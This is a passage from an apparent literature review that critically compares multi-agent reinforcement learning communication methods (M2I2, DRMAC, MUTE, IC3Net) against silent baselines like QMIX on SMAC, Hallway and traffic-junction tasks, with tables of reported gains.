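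Their summary table reports "communication efficiency", the gain over a silent version divided by the share of messages sent. M2I2 and SMS send about 60% of messages, and the others send all of them. Multiplying the efficiency by that share gives the gains below, in percentage points. The silent version is QMIX for every method except SMS, which uses DOP.

| Method | Hallway | SMAC | Communication maps |
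|---|---|---|---|
| M2I2 | 99.4 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| MASIA | 98.6 | 46.5 | 28.5 |
| TarMAC | 49.6 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| MAIC | 0.0 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| SMS | 0.0 | 8.2 | 25.1 |

The division makes M2I2's lead over MASIA look larger. On SMAC, M2I2's efficiency is 98.7% and MASIA's is 46.5%, but M2I2's gain is only 13 points larger. On a predator-prey task, their efficiency scores differ by 71%, but their gains in reward, 33.5 for M2I2 and 32.5 for MASIA, differ by only 3%.

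A gain of 99.4 points in Hallway means QMIX won almost no games. This version has four agents that start up to 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps from the goal. As with two agents, a silent convention (here, everyone enters on step 10) would win every game, so the whole gain comes from better learning. A communication channel alone was not enough to produce it, since MAIC and SMS also have one and gained nothing.

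M2I2's reported gain of 59.2 points over QMIX on ordinary SMAC maps implies that QMIX won at most 40.8% of its battles on average. The tuned QMIX of Hu and colleagues won at least 75% on each of nine harder maps, including corridor, which is also in M2I2's tests. No method could gain more than 25 points over a baseline that strong. Shorter training may explain some of the difference, but most of M2I2's reported gain on these maps probably reflects a weak QMIX baseline.

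The result on the communication maps is more convincing. On the map with one Overseer and two Roaches, M2I2 improved on silent versions of five learners (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, MAPPO and MADDPG), so a fault in one learner could not explain the gain. The Roaches on this map also need to be told where the enemy is. However, none of Sun and colleagues' ablations removes the messages while keeping M2I2's extra training objectives. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes that control, and its extra objective helped the silent agents too.

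*Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (Sun, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DRMAC, a method built on QMIX that filters each agent's summary of its incoming messages. The researchers compared it with rival methods, all at their official settings, on eight tasks: two versions of Hallway, three of SMAC's hardest maps and three communication maps. Nearly all the communicating methods beat QMIX, and DRMAC led on almost all the tasks.

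QMIX's low scores do not support their conclusion that these tasks inherently require a lot of communication. Tuned silent QMIX has won 100% of battles on MMM2 and 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, two of the SMAC maps. The low scores show only that QMIX did badly with those settings, which could also happen on a task where messages are useless.

The DRMAC study also contains evidence that messages can hurt performance. It set random parts of each agent's message summary to zero in trained MASIA and SMS teams, and some of the altered teams did better than the originals. Part of this may be luck, because each result comes from only a few episodes, and among many random masks some will come out ahead by chance.

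### MUTE and the maps that keep their win rates without messages

MUTE, a 2026 method, starts from agents that communicate freely and then removes most of their messages. *MUTE* describes three stages:

1. The team trains for 2 million steps with unrestricted messages, using a network based on MASIA.
2. For 0.5 million steps, an estimator learns the value of each message, defined as Q(τ, a) − Q(τ, ã). Here a is the team's joint action, and ã is the joint action if the sender's teammates had to choose again without that message.
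3. For 1.5 million steps, training shrinks the messages whose estimated value is below a threshold. A second term keeps each agent's action values close to those of the original team.

The table shows win rates and the share of messages still sent, at the default threshold and at double that threshold. All figures are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Default: wins | Default: messages | Stricter: wins | Stricter: messages |
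|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 72 | 1 | 49 | 2 |
| MMM2 | 86 | 2 | 80 | 1 |
| SMACv2, Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 55 | 3 | 54 | 0 |
| SMACv2, Terran, 10 vs 10 | 57 | 5 | 48 | 0 |
| One Overseer, ten Banelings | 74 | 8 | 39 | 0 |
| One Overseer, two Roaches | 81 | 23 | 57 | 7 |
| Traffic junction, medium | 84 | 2 | 76 | 1 |

Results on the two Overseer maps are consistent with the maps' design. On the map with ten Banelings, 8% of the messages from 11 agents is about one message per step, which would fit a team in which only the Overseer needs to send messages. Removing those messages as well cut the win rate from 74% to 39%.

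On corridor, MMM2 and the Zerg scenario, the team kept its win rate with 1–3% of its messages. Messages may matter only during training, when they help agents find a good policy that they can later follow alone, or these maps may never have needed messages.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different questions. In the Zerg scenario, the stricter threshold produced a team that sends no messages and wins 54% of its battles, so messages are not needed to play at that level. It is still unclear whether agents could have learned that policy without messages during training.

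There is some evidence that silent methods can match communicating ones. MAPPO, which sends no messages, won 77% of its battles on corridor after 4 million steps, compared with 73% for MUTE. Ellis and colleagues found that at least one of their two algorithms could win on MMM2 when its only information about the battle was the list of available actions. On the Terran map, other baselines also overtook MUTE by the end of training, and the researchers themselves say that SMACv2's randomness favours silent methods.

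Other results suggest that messages help during training. After 2 million steps, when MUTE's team had finished learning to play, MAPPO won only 42% on corridor. MUTE also beat both silent baselines, MAPPO and QMIX, in the Zerg scenario. But these baselines differ from MUTE's network in more than messages, and an on-policy method like MAPPO usually needs more steps. The study does not include the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train MUTE's own network from the start for the same 4 million steps with its message inputs set to zero.

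Removing the messages also lowers the win rate, which the headline comparison does not show. MUTE's win rates are close to those of the freely communicating team after 2 million steps. But on the map with ten Banelings, a communicating team trained for the full 4 million steps won 87% of its battles, while MUTE won 77% in the same set of runs.

The traffic junction result is harder to explain. Ten cars over 40 steps have at most 400 chances to send a message, so using 2% of them means about eight messages per episode. MUTE's team succeeded 84% of the time with that few, while the silent teams of Singh and colleagues succeeded 3.4% of the time on what appears to be the same task. Either a few well-timed messages raise the success rate by about 80 percentage points, or a silent policy can do much better than the earlier controls did. Testing a silent version of MUTE's network would settle this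 as well.

### The gains side by side

Gains hold up against a matched silent control only for DIAL and on the traffic junction, combat and divided-digit tasks. NDQ's gain on its communication maps comes close to meeting this standard, because its baseline, QMIX, lacks only the messages and the parts that support them. M2I2 and DRMAC show gains on ordinary SMAC maps, but against a QMIX baseline that appears weak, and MUTE is compared only with rival algorithms. A dash means that the main text gives no figure.

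| Method and task | Silent rival | Runs | Silent score | Score with messages | Same learner? | Silent rival's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, coloured digits | Same network, no channel | "Several" | 0 | Curve only | Yes | Same as DIAL |
| IC3Net, easy junction | Same network, no messages | 5 | 30% | 93% | Yes | Learning rate tuned |
| Weil and colleagues, easy junction | Same network, no messages | 5 | 30% | 97% | Yes | Based on IC3Net's |
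| IC3Net, medium junction | Same network, no messages | 5 | 3% | 89% | Yes | Learning rate tuned |
| IC3Net, hard junction | Best silent team | 5 | 47% | 72% | Yes, but a different reward | Learning rate tuned |
| IC3Net, combat | Same network, no messages | 5 | 75% | 87% | Yes | Learning rate tuned |
| Weil and colleagues, divided digit | Same network, no messages | 5 | 82% | 97% | Yes | Same as the method's |
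| NDQ, Hallway with two agents | QMIX | 5 | About 50% | 100% | Yes | Default |
| NDQ, communication maps | QMIX | 5 | Curve only | Curve only | Yes | Default |
| M2I2, Hallway with four agents | QMIX | 5 | About 0% | About 100% | Yes | – |
| M2I2, ordinary SMAC maps | QMIX | 5 | At most 41% | 59 points higher | Yes | – |
| DRMAC, eight tasks | QMIX | – | Curve only | Curve only | Yes | Official, not retuned |
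| MUTE, corridor | MAPPO | 5 | 77% | 73% | No | Original code |
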